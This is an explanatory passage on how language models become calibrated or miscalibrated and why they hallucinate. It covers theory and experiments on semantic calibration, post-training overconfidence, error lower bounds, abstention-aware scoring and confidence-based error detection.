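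Suppose a model is instead right on only 60% of those questions. Its training loss would fall by about 0.02 per question if the total probability of the top meaning were lowered from 0.7 to 0.6 and the relative probabilities of its phrasings stayed the same. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy to learn, so a pretrained model should be calibrated if these adjustments are easy to learn.

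This is difficult because a language model can only change the probability of a meaning one token at a time. An answer may begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", and the last two could lead to any city. To make the right adjustment at the first token, the model must be able to predict how likely it is to end up at "Paris", but not whether "Paris" is correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues derive three conditions from this. The model must have trained on the ordinary next-token loss, the questions must resemble its training data, and the model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. They haven't fully proved that these conditions are enough, because the assumption about pretraining and the step about what is easy to learn have only partial theoretical support.

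The test of the theory used 50 sampled answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. This is consistent with the idea that wording doesn't affect calibration once equivalent answers are counted together.

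The exceptions also fitted the theory. Pretrained models were poorly calibrated on maths when they reasoned before answering, because they couldn't predict which answer their reasoning would reach. They were underconfident. For example, if 60% of the reasoning chains reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right but has a confidence of only 60%. Over many easy problems like this, accuracy is near 100% but average confidence is much lower.

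In a more direct test, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. They tested five Qwen2.5 models on school maths, with each style of answer. Calibration was better where the add-on predicted the distribution well. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the test covered only one family of models and one dataset.

They expect TruthfulQA to be an exception, though they didn't test it, because its questions were chosen to trigger misconceptions and so aren't representative of the training data. Kadavath and colleagues had found that large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when they could see the answer options, so the result may depend on whether the model has to produce the answer itself.

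The theory also suggests why image classifiers are overconfident more often than language models. Developers often keep training a classifier as long as its accuracy improves, even if its loss on new images gets worse, but they usually stop training a language model before its loss on new text starts to rise.

### What post-training changes

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. This *post-training* can damage calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but after reinforcement learning its probabilities no longer matched its accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the comparison.

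A simple case shows why reinforcement learning has this effect. Suppose one of two answers is right with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer. If the model chooses each answer with the probability that it is right, its expected reward is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If it always chooses the likelier answer, its expected reward is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model's probability for that answer towards 1, though the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

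Calibration depends on the type of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example replies with the next-token loss were better calibrated than a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Many other post-trained models they tested were also miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

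Damage to calibration doesn't necessarily damage the ranking of answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked very badly calibrated, but that dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. With two options, this changes a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.90 to 0.71, which preserves their order. In that case, post-training had made the probabilities more extreme without removing the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that temperature can't fix. If every MSP reached 1, the scores could no longer be used to rank answers.

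Plaut and colleagues found that the MSP still ranks answers usefully in many chat models. But they didn't test the pretrained versions of those models, so their results don't show whether post-training made the rankings better or worse. Nakkiran and colleagues tested both versions of many models but reported calibration and accuracy, not AUROC. Neither study covers the frontier models of 2026, whose developers use much more reinforcement learning than developers did in 2023, so how well the MSP ranks these models' answers is an open question.

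### Generation errors as a valid-or-not classification

Kalai and colleagues use a different reduction to explain why pretrained models produce falsehoods. They divide all plausible texts into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid text. They imagine a test in which half the examples are training texts and half are drawn uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$. A language model can be used as a classifier for this test by labeling a text valid when its probability under the model is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.

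If $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that are errors and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is its misclassification rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

$$\mathrm{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own outputs and the training texts exceed the threshold. The proof adds up the two kinds of misclassification:

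1. Each error above the threshold has a probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ of being the model's output. The share of errors that the classifier wrongly accepts is therefore no larger than the probability that the model generates one of them.
2. The share of training texts that the classifier wrongly rejects is within $\delta$ of the share of the model's own outputs that fall below the threshold.
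3. Valid texts make up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of those low-probability outputs, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest are errors.

If a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365, every date falls below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects them all, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test. The lower bound on the model's error rate is then $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, just below its real error rate of 364/365.

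For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on how often each fact appears in training. The share of facts that appear exactly once estimates how much the data leave out. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. Their formal bound is weaker for small datasets. With a million training examples, its correction terms reduce the guaranteed minimum from 20% to about 8%, and any miscalibration reduces it further. Kalai and Vempala had proved a similar result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for a setting without prompts or "I don't know" answers.

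The theorem limits how often a threshold on sequence probability, the classifier used in its proof, can misclassify the test's examples. If a calibrated model makes errors in 5% of its outputs and valid texts are rare, the threshold misclassifies at most about 2.5% of the test. But the errors in the test are random, while a user needs to detect the errors that the model itself produces. If all of the 5% are falsehoods that the model learned as firmly as the facts, sequence probability could identify nearly every random error and still have an AUROC of 50% on the model's own outputs.

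The errors that the theorem makes unavoidable are easier to detect than learned falsehoods. A model without information about a birthday should spread its probability over many dates, so any date it gives will have a low probability. Learned falsehoods come from mistakes in the training data, and the theorem assumes there are none. The theorem therefore explains why calibrated models make mistakes, but it doesn't rule out using confidence to detect them.

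A model can avoid such errors by declining to answer, although most benchmarks discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$, which is Chow's rule. (For $t = 0.75$ the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Such a test would measure whether a model abstains at the right times, without needing to combine the probabilities of every phrasing of an answer.

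### Long answers and questions the model can't answer

A single valid-or-not label can't describe a long answer well, because the answer may contain many claims. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural. If a biography makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, it has only a 36% chance of containing no errors. A P(True) of 0.36 would be well calibrated, but it wouldn't help a reader find any mistakes.

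Grouping by meaning has a similar problem. If two sampled biographies have an 80% chance of agreeing on each of 20 details, they agree on all 20 about 1% of the time. Ten samples will then usually form ten groups, with an entropy near the maximum of 2.30, whether the samples differ in a few dates or in almost everything. Checking each claim separately would avoid this, but 20 claims with ten samples each require 200 short answers, and the software must first split the text into claims correctly.

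The closed-set assumption becomes a problem again when a question is outside the model's knowledge. If all four options are wrong, the model still has to divide its probability among them, much as a cat-and-dog classifier does with a photograph of an aeroplane. Adding a "none of the above" option helps only if the model chooses it when the other options are wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues tried to detect such questions before the model answered. They trained an additional output to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. After training on trivia, its AUROC for identifying questions the model could usually answer was 86% on new trivia questions and 93% on arithmetic, but only 69% on programming tasks and 61% on predicting the last word of a passage. When the training also included examples of those tasks, AUROC rose to 88% on programming and 85% on last-word prediction. The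 predictions were also often badly calibrated on tasks missing from the training.

Comparing samples works better when the model's guesses vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Those answers have a semantic entropy of 1.10. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", all ten of its answers were either 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1. Two distinct answers have an entropy of at most 0.69, so a threshold of 1 would flag the birthdays but accept the wrong counts.
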